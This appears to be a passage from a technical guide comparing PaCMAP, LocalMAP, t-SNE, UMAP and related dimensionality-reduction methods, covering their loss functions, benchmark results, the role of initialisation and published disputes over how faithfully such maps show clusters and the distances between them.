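PaCMAP pulls near and mid-near pairs together and pushes further pairs apart. The name "mid-near" is slightly misleading. PaCMAP picks a point's mid-near partner by sampling six random points and taking the second closest, which is on average closer than about 71% of the dataset. For the mammoth's 10,000 points, that is roughly the 2,900th nearest neighbour.

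If D = 1 + r² for each pair, the loss is

w₁ Σ D / (10 + D) + w₂ Σ D / (10,000 + D) + w₃ Σ 1 / (1 + D)

with the sums running over near, mid-near and further pairs respectively. Every pair of the same kind has the same weight, but the weights change during the run:

| Steps | Near (w₁) | Mid-near (w₂) | Further (w₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | falls steadily from 1,000 to 3 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
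| 201–450 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

PaCMAP's first stage puts the large parts of the dataset in place. The second improves the neighbourhoods while a weak attraction between mid-near pairs holds the layout together. The third uses only near and further pairs, and the repulsion between further pairs sharpens the boundaries between clusters. When Wang and colleagues started the layout from random positions, the mammoth's overall shape emerged under the mid-near attraction, while on MNIST the later stages made more difference.

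### One near pair at two distances

The constants 10 and 10,000 set the distances at which the attraction works. For a near pair with a weight of 1, the attraction is the slope of the loss, 20r / (10 + D)².

Suppose two neighbouring points on the mammoth's foot are 2 units apart in the map. Then D = 5, the loss is 5/15 = 0.33 and the pull is 40/225 = 0.18. If they are 10 units apart, D = 101, the loss is 101/111 = 0.91 and the pull is 200/12,321 = 0.016. The more distant pair has almost three times the loss but an eleventh of the pull. The pull is strongest at about 1.9 units and weakens beyond that, so PaCMAP does little to bring neighbours back together once they are far apart in the map.

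The next table compares this with the other two kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Force at 2 units | At 10 units | At 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, weight 1 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |
| Mid-near, weight 1,000 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Mid-near, weight 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0059 | 0.019 |
| Further, weight 1 (repulsion) | 0.11 | 0.0019 | 0.000016 |

The mid-near pull grows with distance up to about 58 units, so it can move parts of the mammoth closer when they are too far apart for the near pairs to pull together. t-SNE and UMAP have no comparable pull between points that are not neighbours.

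### Six principles for a good loss

Wang and colleagues compared losses that worked with losses that failed, identified six principles, and derived PaCMAP's loss from them. The principles describe the forces on a point from one neighbour that should be close to it and one far point that should not.

1. The loss rises when the neighbour moves away and falls when the far point moves away.
2. Once the far point is far enough away, pulling the neighbour closer matters much more than pushing the far point farther.
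3. If the far point is too close, pushing it away matters more than pulling in a distant neighbour.
4. If the neighbour is already very close, the forces are small, because there is little left to gain.
5. The push on a far point is strong at close range and fades as the point moves away.
6. The pull on a neighbour is strongest at moderately short distances and fades at long ones, because a plane cannot keep every neighbour.

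The near pair above illustrates the sixth principle, with a pull of 0.18 at 2 units and 0.016 at 10.

As evidence, Wang and colleagues mapped MNIST with four losses from their failed attempts to design a method. All four satisfied the first principle. One violated the sixth because its pull kept growing with distance, and the digit clusters overlapped. Another violated the fifth because its push was weak at close range, and the digits were packed too tightly. Each loss differed from the successful ones in several ways, so these tests do not isolate the effect of any single principle. TriMap also seems to violate the fifth principle, but this rarely matters because its starting layout usually keeps far points apart.

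The six principles cover only neighbours and far points, so a loss can satisfy them all and still produce an embedding that scatters the mammoth's legs. PaCMAP adds mid-near pairs to preserve global structure.

### How much the mid-near pairs contribute

Wang and colleagues tested this on the mammoth and on an S-shaped sheet with a hole in it, giving each point 0, 2, 5 or 8 mid-near pairs. Judging the maps by eye, they found that PaCMAP recovered more of the overall shape as the number of pairs rose. In a separate test, extreme numbers of mid-near pairs overwhelmed the other forces and damaged both local and global structure, so they recommend keeping half as many mid-near pairs as near pairs.

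James Melville, a co-author of the original UMAP paper, ran independent tests by editing PaCMAP's code and reported the results in *Way Too Many Images of PaCMAP Embeddings*. When he switched off the mid-near forces but kept the PCA start, many datasets looked much the same as before. But CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, split into three chunks. Melville suspects that its PCA start was too spread out for the near pairs to work, and that rescaling the start might have fixed this. On another dataset with a spread-out start, the global scores were better without the mid-near forces.

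In Melville's test, which used 15 neighbours rather than 10, the mammoth's leg separated from the body both with and without the mid-near forces, although one global measure was better with them. The mid-near pairs therefore do not guarantee an intact skeleton, even when the starting positions are good. They seem to matter most when the starting positions are random or badly scaled.

Melville also replaced the mid-near pairs with random ones. This tests whether any long-range attraction would work as well, since the second closest of six random points is often not much closer than a random point. The mammoth lost a tusk, and several datasets scored clearly worse on global measures, so choosing the second closest point does seem to help. On one dataset, however, Melville preferred the map made with random pairs because it had unfolded a curved surface properly. That map scored lower on the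 global measure because unfolding a surface changes the straight-line distances across it.

The order of the stages also matters. When Melville switched off the near pairs for the first 200 steps, the near pairs could not pull neighbours back together afterwards. This is expected, because their pull is weak between points 10 units apart.

Another test, on MNIST, changed only the mid-near weight during the first 100 steps. Under the default schedule, the cluster of 1s moved from the left of the PCA initialisation to the right of the map. With the weight fixed at 500, it ended in the middle, and with 50 it stayed near its starting place. The clusters kept their familiar shapes in all three maps. The three arrangements of the digits were quite different but scored almost the same. Recall at k = 15 was 15% for all three, and triplet accuracy was 61%, 64% and 62%.

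That recall is much closer to the UMAP-like map's in the previous section than to standard t-SNE's. The setups differed, but PaCMAP appears to keep about as few exact neighbours as UMAP.

By default, PaCMAP first uses PCA to reduce data with more than 100 dimensions to 100. In Melville's tests, turning this step off visibly changed the maps of a gene-activity dataset and a collection of newsgroup posts. Anyone who compares PaCMAP with UMAP on hidden states at their default settings may therefore be comparing maps made from different inputs.

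### Scores on twelve datasets

The main numerical comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, so PaCMAP's own developers ran it. Their twelve datasets ranged from 400 photographs of faces to 4 million records of network traffic. Besides the mammoth, the S-shaped sheet and MNIST, they included photographs of objects and clothing, newsgroup posts and measurements of cells. They used four measures:

- k-NN accuracy, the share of points whose label matches a prediction from their nearest neighbours in the map.
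- SVM accuracy, the share of points that a support vector machine labels correctly. This is a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. They trained it on four fifths of the map and tested it on the rest.
- Random triplet accuracy.
- Centroid triplet accuracy, which applies the triplet test to the centres of the labelled classes.

The first two measure local structure only through class labels, so a map can replace every neighbour with another point of the same class without lowering either score. The other two measure global structure.

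The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. Its last three rows come from artificial 50-dimensional data with 5 large groups. Each large group contains 5 medium groups, and each medium group contains 5 small clusters of 500 points.

| Dataset | Measure | t-SNE | UMAP | TriMap | PaCMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth | SVM | 92.7 | 94.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| | Random triplets | 70.1 | 81.6 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
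| | Centroid triplets | 65.4 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 87.7 |
| MNIST | SVM | 96.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| | Random triplets | 60.0 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| | Centroid triplets | 65.0 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 77.2 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | SVM | 75.4 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| | Random triplets | 67.9 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| | Centroid triplets | 72.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| Objects (COIL-100) | SVM | 91.1 | 87.9 | 73.7 | 93.3 |
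| | Random triplets | 57.7 | 56.8 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| | Centroid triplets | 62.5 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | SVM | 43.5 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 44.7 |
| | Random triplets | 64.5 | 66.4 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| | Centroid triplets | 78.7 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| Groups within groups | SVM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Random triplets | 50.8 | 50.6 | 66.5 | 80.1 |
| | Centroid triplets | 49.9 | 49.7 | 65.1 | 79.4 |

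On the mammoth, the scores match the pictures. t-SNE put the most triplets in the wrong order, and TriMap and PaCMAP were practically tied for the fewest. Of the eight labelled datasets that all four methods could finish, TriMap had the lowest SVM accuracy on seven and PaCMAP had the highest on five. For k-NN accuracy, t-SNE was arguably the best and TriMap the worst.

PaCMAP's advantage in global structure is less consistent. On the digits and the clothing, UMAP placed the class centres better than PaCMAP. On random triplets from MNIST, all four methods scored between 60% and 62%, not far above guessing. Every method failed on the newsgroup posts, where the classifier reached 79.2% on the original data but no more than 44.7% on any of the maps.

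In the artificial groups, every method separated the small clusters perfectly, but t-SNE and UMAP arranged them no better than chance, so the local scores are a poor guide to the layout. PaCMAP kept related clusters closer together, although without colours, none of the maps had visible boundaries around the larger groups.

Wang and colleagues tried three settings for each method and reported the best result for each measure separately, so a method's SVM and triplet scores may come from different maps.

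They also found that PaCMAP was the fastest method, taking 52 seconds on MNIST, compared with 69 for UMAP, 74 for TriMap and 842 for t-SNE. In a later comparison by largely the same group, UMAP took 28 seconds and PaCMAP again took 52, so the ranking depends on the software and the computer.

### Tests on gene activity and newer scores

*Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared eight methods on ten datasets of gene activity in single cells. The criteria were local structure, global structure, sensitivity to settings, sensitivity to preprocessing, and speed. Three of the four researchers had also developed PaCMAP, so the comparison is not independent.

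Their local tests included k-NN recall at k = 5, which does not use labels. t-SNE had the highest recall on every dataset. PaCMAP ranked at the top with t-SNE and UMAP only when the test used cell-type labels. This fits Melville's result on the digits. PaCMAP keeps points among others of the same kind, but t-SNE better preserves their exact neighbours.

TriMap had the highest random triplet accuracy, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to its triplet loss. PaCMAP and PCA also did well. But PCA was better than t-SNE, UMAP, TriMap and PaCMAP at preserving which cell types were nearest to each other. A researcher interested only in the layout of the classes should therefore also look at a PCA map.

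For the two sensitivity criteria, Huang and colleagues looked at the distance between two related types of immune cell. In t-SNE and UMAP maps, this distance varied widely with the settings and with the number of dimensions PCA kept beforehand. TriMap and PaCMAP were fairly stable when the number of PCA dimensions changed. Stability is useful, but a stable layout can still be wrong.

A blog post from Duke University, where most of PaCMAP's developers worked, lists TriMap and PCA among the methods that fail basic sanity checks, although both scored well on preserving global structure in Huang and colleagues' tests.

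Wizwand's *Dimensionality Reduction on MNIST (Random Triplet Accuracy)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists January 2026 scores for the four methods and a newer one, JORC-UMAP. t-SNE came first with 62.5%, followed by JORC-UMAP with 62%, PaCMAP with 61.6%, UMAP with 61.5% and TriMap with 60.8%. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, Wizwand's *Dimensionality Reduction on USPS (RTE)* lists PaCMAP first with 66.5%, t-SNE with 66.4%, UMAP with 66% and TriMap last with 64.4%. The figures probably come from JORC-UMAP's developers, who have an interest in the result. t-SNE had tied for last on MNIST in Wang and colleagues' tests, so gaps of one or two points on digits are a weak reason to choose one method over another.

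### LocalMAP

On the full MNIST set, PaCMAP puts six of the digits into two large clusters of three digits each. In *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) mapped each cluster by itself, and its three digits separated. They concluded that the digits were separate in the data, but the map of the full set did not show it.

Some near pairs link images of different digits, and the attraction between these false neighbours holds the clusters together. There is also too little repulsion between adjacent clusters, because PaCMAP draws its further pairs from the whole dataset. Only a small share of those pairs connect any two particular digits when all ten are included, and the expected number is about 3.3 times as high with three digits.

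Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that the ratio of near to further pairs between two clusters grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The proof assumes that the sizes of the two clusters and the chance of a near pair between them stay fixed. These assumptions are reasonable if the dataset grows by gaining other clusters. If every cluster grows equally, the ratio stays about the same, because each point still has a fixed number of near pairs.

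Their method, LocalMAP, runs PaCMAP's first two stages and changes the third in two ways:

- It multiplies each near pair's loss by about 5/√D. This factor is 2.2 for points 2 units apart and 0.5 for points 10 units apart, so short links count for more and long ones for less.
- Every 10 steps, it draws new further pairs from points that are within about 10 units of each other in the map. The repulsion then acts where clusters touch.

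Neither change alone separated the digits clearly. With both, LocalMAP separated all ten digits in every run. Its silhouette score on MNIST was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for PaCMAP, 0.52 for UMAP, 0.41 for TriMap and 0.35 for t-SNE. On the clothing images it tied with UMAP and PaCMAP at 0.19, and on the newsgroup posts every method scored below zero.

LocalMAP weakens links in the data that are long in the map after the second stage, which can widen the gap further. In the published formula, the adjusted loss peaks at a distance of 3 units and then falls, so following its slope exactly would push neighbours beyond that distance further apart. Weakening long links works well if they are errors, as many of those between different digits are. But if two groups of hidden states really do merge gradually, the links between them are the evidence for it. The silhouette score does not distinguish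 these cases, because a wider gap between labelled groups raises it even if the method has exaggerated that gap.

### ParamRepulsor

In their basic form, all four methods place only the points in the original table. A researcher who later collects more hidden states has to make a new map, and the clusters may land in different places. A parametric method avoids this by training a neural network to turn each input into a position, so new points can be added to the existing map.

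Huang, Wang and Rudin found in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) that parametric versions of such methods were worse than the ordinary ones at showing the boundaries between clusters. Their method, ParamRepulsor, is a parametric relative of PaCMAP that adds extra repulsion for "hard negatives", which are pairs of dissimilar points that the network does not separate well. It finds these pairs without labels. They report that it preserves local structure better, with no loss on global measures. It runs faster than the parametric version of UMAP but slower than one parametric relative of t-SNE. The best design for the network remains an open question.

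The network assigns a position to any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. One should check a new hidden state's nearest neighbours in the original space before treating its position on such a map as a sign of what it resembles.

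## Whether the distance between clusters means anything

The forces in t-SNE and UMAP hardly depend on how far apart distant points are in the data, so they give little support for the usual conclusion that clusters close together on the map are more alike than clusters far apart. But the points' starting positions can carry information that the forces don't, and much of the evidence about global structure is actually evidence about starting positions.

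### t-SNE and UMAP with matched starts

In 2019 Becht and colleagues, including two of UMAP's developers, argued in *Nature Biotechnology* that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE and gives more consistent maps from run to run. But their t-SNE programs started from random positions, while their UMAP program started from Laplacian eigenmaps. This method keeps points that are linked in the neighbour graph as close together as possible, and it can often produce a good layout by itself.

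Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, separated the effect of initialization from that of the algorithm. Their simplest test used 7,000 points on a circle with very slight noise. With random initialization, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. When t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, which give the same layout for this dataset, both methods preserved the circle. They left all other settings at their defaults, and both programs rescale an informative initialization to the size of their usual random one, so only the initial arrangement of the points changed.

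The failures from random starts make sense because each link holds only a short stretch of the circle together, and none connects opposite sides. t-SNE links each point to 90 others, about 45 in each direction around the circle, so it takes nearly 80 links to get from a point to the one opposite. With UMAP's 15 neighbours, it takes about 500.

Kobak and Linderman also reran Becht and colleagues' benchmark on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. This time the informative starts differed, with t-SNE using PCA and UMAP using Laplacian eigenmaps. The first score in the table is the correlation between distances in the data and in the map, over nearly 50 million pairs of cells. The second is the correlation between the cells' coordinates in a map of the full dataset and in maps of random subsamples of 200,000 cells. Each entry lists the three datasets in the same order.

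| Method and start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

An informative start raised the average distance score from 0.29 to 0.51 for t-SNE and from 0.31 to 0.52 for UMAP, while the choice of algorithm changed it by only about 0.02. Kobak and Linderman found no evidence that UMAP itself preserves global structure better than t-SNE. UMAP scored higher on the first dataset and t-SNE on the second, but the starts differed, so these gaps may not come from the algorithms.

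Even the best scores are modest. A correlation of 0.70 means the original distances account for about half of the variation in the map distances, and 0.30 means 9%. The second score measures consistency rather than accuracy. PCA gives almost the same starting layout for a large subsample as for the full dataset, so the maps would agree even if that layout were misleading.

Random starts can also split real groups. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a UMAP plot of blood cells, made from a random start, in which natural killer cells formed separate groups on opposite sides of a cluster of other cells. The groups shared many neighbours in the original data, so the gap between them was artificial. UMAP's usual start put the natural killer cells next to the T cells, many of which were their neighbours.

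One objection is that an informative start might impose its own global layout. In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019), Dmitry Kobak and Philipp Berens found that t-SNE preserves a PCA layout during optimisation without reaching a worse final solution. They also point out that a random start imposes a layout too, one that often changes with the random seed. This is a good argument against random starts, but if the arrangement of the clusters comes from PCA, it reflects only two directions in the data, and clusters that differ in other directions may start in the same place.

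Kobak and Berens also recommend a perplexity of about 1% of the sample size for single-cell data, which helps preserve structure at intermediate scales. For 10,000 hidden states, the perplexity would be 100, and t-SNE would link each point to 300 others.

### Random starts for TriMap and PaCMAP

In the PaCMAP paper's experiments, UMAP and TriMap gave much worse maps from random starting positions than from their usual ones. Changing the settings did not restore the lost quality. The maps were consistently poor across runs, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that a layout is right.

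In one experiment, TriMap was run from a PCA start and from a random start, each with and without the random triplets. It lost the global structure whenever it started from random positions. Neighbours that start too far apart attract each other too weakly to come together, so the plot can wrongly show one group as two clusters.

But a good starting layout is not always enough. On the two-dimensional line mentioned earlier, t-SNE and UMAP had trouble with every starting layout tried. TriMap's result depended heavily on which one was used, while PaCMAP reliably recovered the overall shape.

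PaCMAP's mid-near pairs make it less dependent on its starting positions, but they can recover only a rough shape, not an exact layout. This is consistent with Melville's results, where changing the weight of these pairs changed how the digits were arranged.

The scale of the starting positions matters too. UMAP normally starts with a layout about 20 units across. Enlarging it a hundredfold would put two linked points that had been 10 units apart 1,000 units apart. By the formula in the section on t-SNE and UMAP, with a = b = 1, their attraction would drop from 0.099 to 0.001, even though they would have a hundred times as far to move. t-SNE programs usually start from a tiny cloud with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so all linked points are close enough for the attraction to pull them together. A PCA layout used as a start also needs rescaling, because raw PCA coordinates can be very large.

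### What a comparison at default settings compares

UMAP starts from Laplacian eigenmaps by default, while TriMap and PaCMAP start from PCA. The default for t-SNE depends on the program and its version. PaCMAP's developers described random positions as the default, but *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024) says that most t-SNE programs use PCA. A comparison of t-SNE and UMAP at default settings can therefore favour UMAP with one t-SNE program and show a tie with another.

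Such a comparison tests the algorithm together with the starting positions and their scale, and any preliminary reduction of the data. Giving all methods the same start removes one of these differences. *Reviewer #2* (2025) analysed separately how t-SNE and UMAP model relations in the data and how they place the points, and concluded that the remaining differences between them seem to come mostly from the placement. Böhm and colleagues likewise found that UMAP's compact clusters come from how it samples repulsive forces.

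If a paper reports only "UMAP, default settings", readers can at least tell how the layout was initialized. For t-SNE, they also need to know the program and version before they can interpret the positions of the clusters.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to draw maps of cells from the activity of thousands of genes, and they often infer developmental relationships from the layout. Chari and Pachter tested whether these maps preserve the properties needed for such inferences, and concluded that distortion makes the maps counter-productive for exploring data.

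Their first test compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data and in the map. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all the different cells on the two lists that appear on both. The average was consistently above 0.7. This measure penalises lost neighbours more heavily than recall does. For example, if a cell keeps 14 of its 30 neighbours, its recall is 47%, but its Jaccard distance is 0.70 because the two lists contain 46 different cells. The loss was still large, and some of it came from the PCA step usually run before the reduction to two dimensions, which also changed many neighbours.

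In the second test, Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their average distance from each other, in the data and in the maps. The correlation between the rankings was 0.4 or lower, and some rankings were reversed. The correlations were at least a third lower than for the higher-dimensional PCA data, which means the final step to two dimensions caused much of the distortion.

They also measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within small groups of cells, including groups whose members were all about equally far apart in the data. In the maps, these ratios grew by a factor of 4 to 200. Some increase is unavoidable in two dimensions. Seven equidistant points have a ratio of 1, but their best flat arrangement, a hexagon with one point in the middle, has a ratio of 2. Most of the measured increase is larger than a plane requires for groups of this size, so it must come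 from the methods.

Chari and Pachter support their case with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about distances. They calculate that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% requires at least 1,842 dimensions, but this is a worst-case figure. Ten thousand points on a flat sheet need only two dimensions, however many genes were measured, so the lemma cannot show how badly a particular map distorts its data.

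For their best-known argument, they trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline while keeping some of the original distances. They then compared an elephant-shaped map with t-SNE and UMAP on how well each kept the distances between the centres of cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant-shaped map did about as well as the other two, and sometimes better.

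Lause and colleagues reproduced these results but disputed their meaning. Both scores are based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. On measures of neighbours and classes, t-SNE and UMAP clearly beat both the elephant and PCA. They had higher recall and label accuracy, as described in the first section, and their silhouette scores were more than 0.3 higher. Their adjusted mutual information, which measures how well clusters found automatically in the map match the cell types after correcting for chance, was more than 0.25 higher.

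The six-point example from the first section shows how far such scores can disagree. It has three planets with one moon each, at positions 0, 1, 10, 11, 30 and 31. The table gives scores for two maps of it. The first is the earlier rearranged map. The second is new, and keeps each planet–moon pair centred in the right place but stretches it until it overlaps the others.

| Positions of A, B, C, D, E, F | Correlation of distances between centres | Points whose nearest neighbour is in their own group |
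|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 31, 30, 11, 10 | −1 | 6 of 6 |
| −13.5, 14.5, −3.5, 24.5, 16.5, 44.5 | 1 | 0 of 6 |

A map can therefore score perfectly on either side's measure and as badly as possible on the other's. The elephant result shows that distances in t-SNE and UMAP maps are no more trustworthy than those in a deliberately arbitrary shape, but not that the groups in those maps are arbitrary.

The cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, so Lause and colleagues' comparison may have been circular. Common software packages make this worse because, as Chari and Pachter point out, they pass the same neighbour graph to the clustering program and the mapping program, so a map that agrees with the clusters is not independent confirmation of them. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types. Again, t-SNE and UMAP separated the types, while PCA and the elephant-shaped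 map did not.

Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its label less well in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional data. But Lause and colleagues found that neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP plots predicted labels about as well as neighbours in the original data, or better. The results may conflict because the first comparison used 50 neighbours and the second used 10, and the datasets were mostly different.

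High accuracy for cell types also doesn't guarantee that a map shows other groupings correctly. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two programs. Both programs mixed the sets to a similar degree in the original space, but UMAP showed one result as well mixed and the other as separate. A map of hidden states from two sets of prompts could mislead in the same way, even if it separated the topics perfectly.

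Chari and Pachter and their critics, Lause and colleagues, both found that t-SNE and UMAP distort the distances between clusters, and both advise against using the maps for later calculations. They disagree about using the maps for exploration. Chari and Pachter argue that a reader cannot tell which features of a map are distortions, and that people adjust the settings until the map looks as they expect. They cite a published case in which researchers inferred the wrong developmental path from how cell types were arranged. Lause and colleagues reply that a map only has to be useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then test in the original data.

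That reply is convincing for clusters, where their measures support it. They also endorse using maps to form hypotheses about relationships between adjacent clusters, but none of their four added measures tests whether such clusters are related. The links between similar digits in the MNIST maps suggest that some are. A gap or a shared border can be a reason to compare two groups, but the comparison has to use the original vectors.

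### How often researchers misread the maps

Well-known guides to reading t-SNE and UMAP, published in 2016 and 2019, both warned that distances between clusters may mean nothing. Jeon and colleagues studied whether researchers follow such advice. From 312 papers in visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data, they kept 136 that used dimensionality reduction to display data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31.

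Jeon and colleagues counted a paper as misusing a method if it used the method for a task that earlier evaluations had found unsuitable, such as judging distances between clusters with t-SNE. Most papers that looked for neighbours, outliers or clusters used a suitable method. A much smaller share of papers that compared distances between clusters did so, though the rates are shown only in a chart. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, but UMAP had the most relative to how often it was used. The pattern was similar among papers published after the two guides.

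Researchers also misused PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places points to reproduce their original distances, about half the time. They generally seem to choose methods without much thought about the task, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice.

The study measured how often researchers relied on a distance between clusters without good grounds. It did not check whether their conclusions were wrong, so a paper could count as misuse even if its clusters happened to be in the right places. The classification also ignored settings and starting positions, mainly because almost none of the papers reported them. A t-SNE map that started from PCA counted the same as one that started from random positions.

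To find out why, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who used these methods, half from visual analytics and half from fields such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might object to anything else, and two had asked ChatGPT for a recommendation. Eight had adjusted settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups, and four of those eight did not understand what the settings did. Adjusting settings in this way is the most worrying of these habits for readers, because the published map may be the one that best matched what its author hoped to see.

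Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on dimensionality reduction. All eight agreed that misuse persists, but this is weak evidence, since they were recruited because they had published papers on the problem. Their explanations are more informative. Five blamed the good software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods less convenient. Two suggested that people prefer pictures with clear clusters.

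Visual analytics may not be typical, since PCA is more common in the fields covered by *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*. The review also found that researchers often use maps both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that can lead to bias.

In the 2025 version of their study, Jeon and colleagues recommended, with some reluctance, letting software choose the method and settings. They imagined a program called VoyagerDR that would pick the best map for a dataset and task. In the 2026 version they are more cautious about automation, because people who never make these choices may not learn to recognise a bad map. They suggest assistants that warn about unsuitable settings but leave the decision to the researcher, along with tutorials and workshops.

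Jeon and colleagues recommend four steps for immediate use: decide on the task, choose a suitable method and quality measure, adjust the settings using that measure, and mark badly placed points. Choosing settings by score is better than choosing them by appearance, but a map can score perfectly on an unsuitable measure and still mislead, as the six-point example shows. The first two steps therefore matter most.

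### Methods that aim to keep density or distance

densMAP and UMATO are variants of UMAP that try to correct some of these problems. densMAP adds a term to UMAP's loss that rewards agreement between the density around each point in the data and in the map, so that a more varied group takes up more space. UMATO works in two phases: it first arranges a set of well-connected points to fix the global layout, then adds the others around them.

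On a two-dimensional test dataset, Jeon and colleagues show that both methods keep distances and cluster density better than t-SNE and UMAP. But data that is already two-dimensional is an easy test, and some of the same researchers developed UMATO. In Chari and Pachter's tests on cell data, the arbitrary Picasso shapes scored about as well as densMAP on distances between and within cell types.

Lause and colleagues note that biologists rarely use MDS, which is designed to preserve distances, because it often fails to show clusters. Someone who needs to know which groups exist and how far apart they are may do better with a t-SNE map and a table of distances between the groups, computed from the original vectors.

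### Neighbourhoods of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. In a map of these features, each point is a learned direction, not a hidden state from a particular text.

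The researchers looked at the "neighbourhoods" of several features. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, they found features for Alcatraz and other things connected with San Francisco. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity of the feature vectors, so these neighbours come from the original space. They also published an interactive UMAP map for browsing the features.

The claim that the bridge and Alcatraz features are close therefore doesn't depend on UMAP. A reader who notices on the map that two other neighbourhoods lie far apart has no such measurement. If the feature vectors are available, the reader can check with one line of code that compares the cosine similarities between the two groups with those between other pairs of groups.

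## Clusters that look sharper than they are

A t-SNE map can exaggerate the gap between two clusters even when it assigns every point to the right one. Bergam and colleagues showed this with "impostor" datasets, whose points are all nearly the same distance apart but produce the same t-SNE maps as data with well-separated clusters. Their main example starts from a public dataset of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells, reduced to 50 dimensions. The t-SNE maps of the original and its impostor are hard to tell apart, although the distances between cells clearly reveal the clusters in the original and are almost uniform in the impostor.

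### Why an added constant disappears

t-SNE's neighbour probability p(j|i) is exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) divided by the sum of such terms over all points other than i. Suppose we add a constant C to every squared distance. The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so do their perplexity and the bandwidth σᵢ. t-SNE's loss depends on the data only through these probabilities, so every possible map has exactly the same loss as before.

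For example, take a point with two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4. With a bandwidth of 1, their probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances doesn't change the probabilities, but the second neighbour goes from being twice as far away as the first to only 1.015 times as far. If 1 and 4 were the squared distances within and between two groups, the silhouette score would fall from 0.5 to 0.015.

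Points with the new distances always exist. We can construct them by moving each original point √(C/2) along its own new dimension, at right angles to all the others. Each point in a pair then adds C/2 to their squared distance, for a total of C.

To build an impostor, Bergam and colleagues multiply all the squared distances by a small number, add 1, and use classical multidimensional scaling to find points with those distances. The multiplication doesn't affect the map, because t-SNE adjusts its bandwidths to match. In the talk *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma starts with distances of 5, 10 and 10, adds 10,000 to each and divides by 10,000, which gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010. The added constant cancels exactly only if these are squared distances.

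Adding a constant doesn't change which of two distances is longer. k-NN recall, trustworthiness, continuity and random triplet accuracy depend only on this order, so a map scores the same whether it is compared with the original data or the impostor. Detecting the impostor requires a measure that uses the sizes of the distances, such as the silhouette score in the original space.

A PCA plot of the impostor would show the clusters too. The private dimensions add the same variance in every direction, so the principal components keep their order. The warning sign is that the first two components would explain only about 0.08% of the total variance, because the 2,638 points are all almost the same distance from each other.

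Running PCA first breaks the exact cancellation because it discards most of the private dimensions. But when Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps. Measuring the separation only after PCA may also overestimate it, so it helps to measure it in the full vectors too.

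Whether the impostor's clusters are false depends on what counts as a cluster. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) warns that a dataset can have a low silhouette score even when a local method lays it out well, so a low score does not prove that there are no clusters. Each point in the impostor keeps the same nearest neighbours as in the original. The groups are therefore real if clusters are defined by nearest neighbours, but the map does not show how weak they are.

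### Three theorems about t-SNE

The theorems concern stationary maps, in which the forces on every point balance, so the optimisation can stop there.

Theorem 3 applies to any dataset divided into groups of at least two points. For any fraction, such as one hundredth, there is another dataset with that fraction of the original's silhouette score and exactly the same stationary maps at every perplexity. A map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score barely above zero. Bergam and colleagues proved similar results for two other measures of cluster strength.

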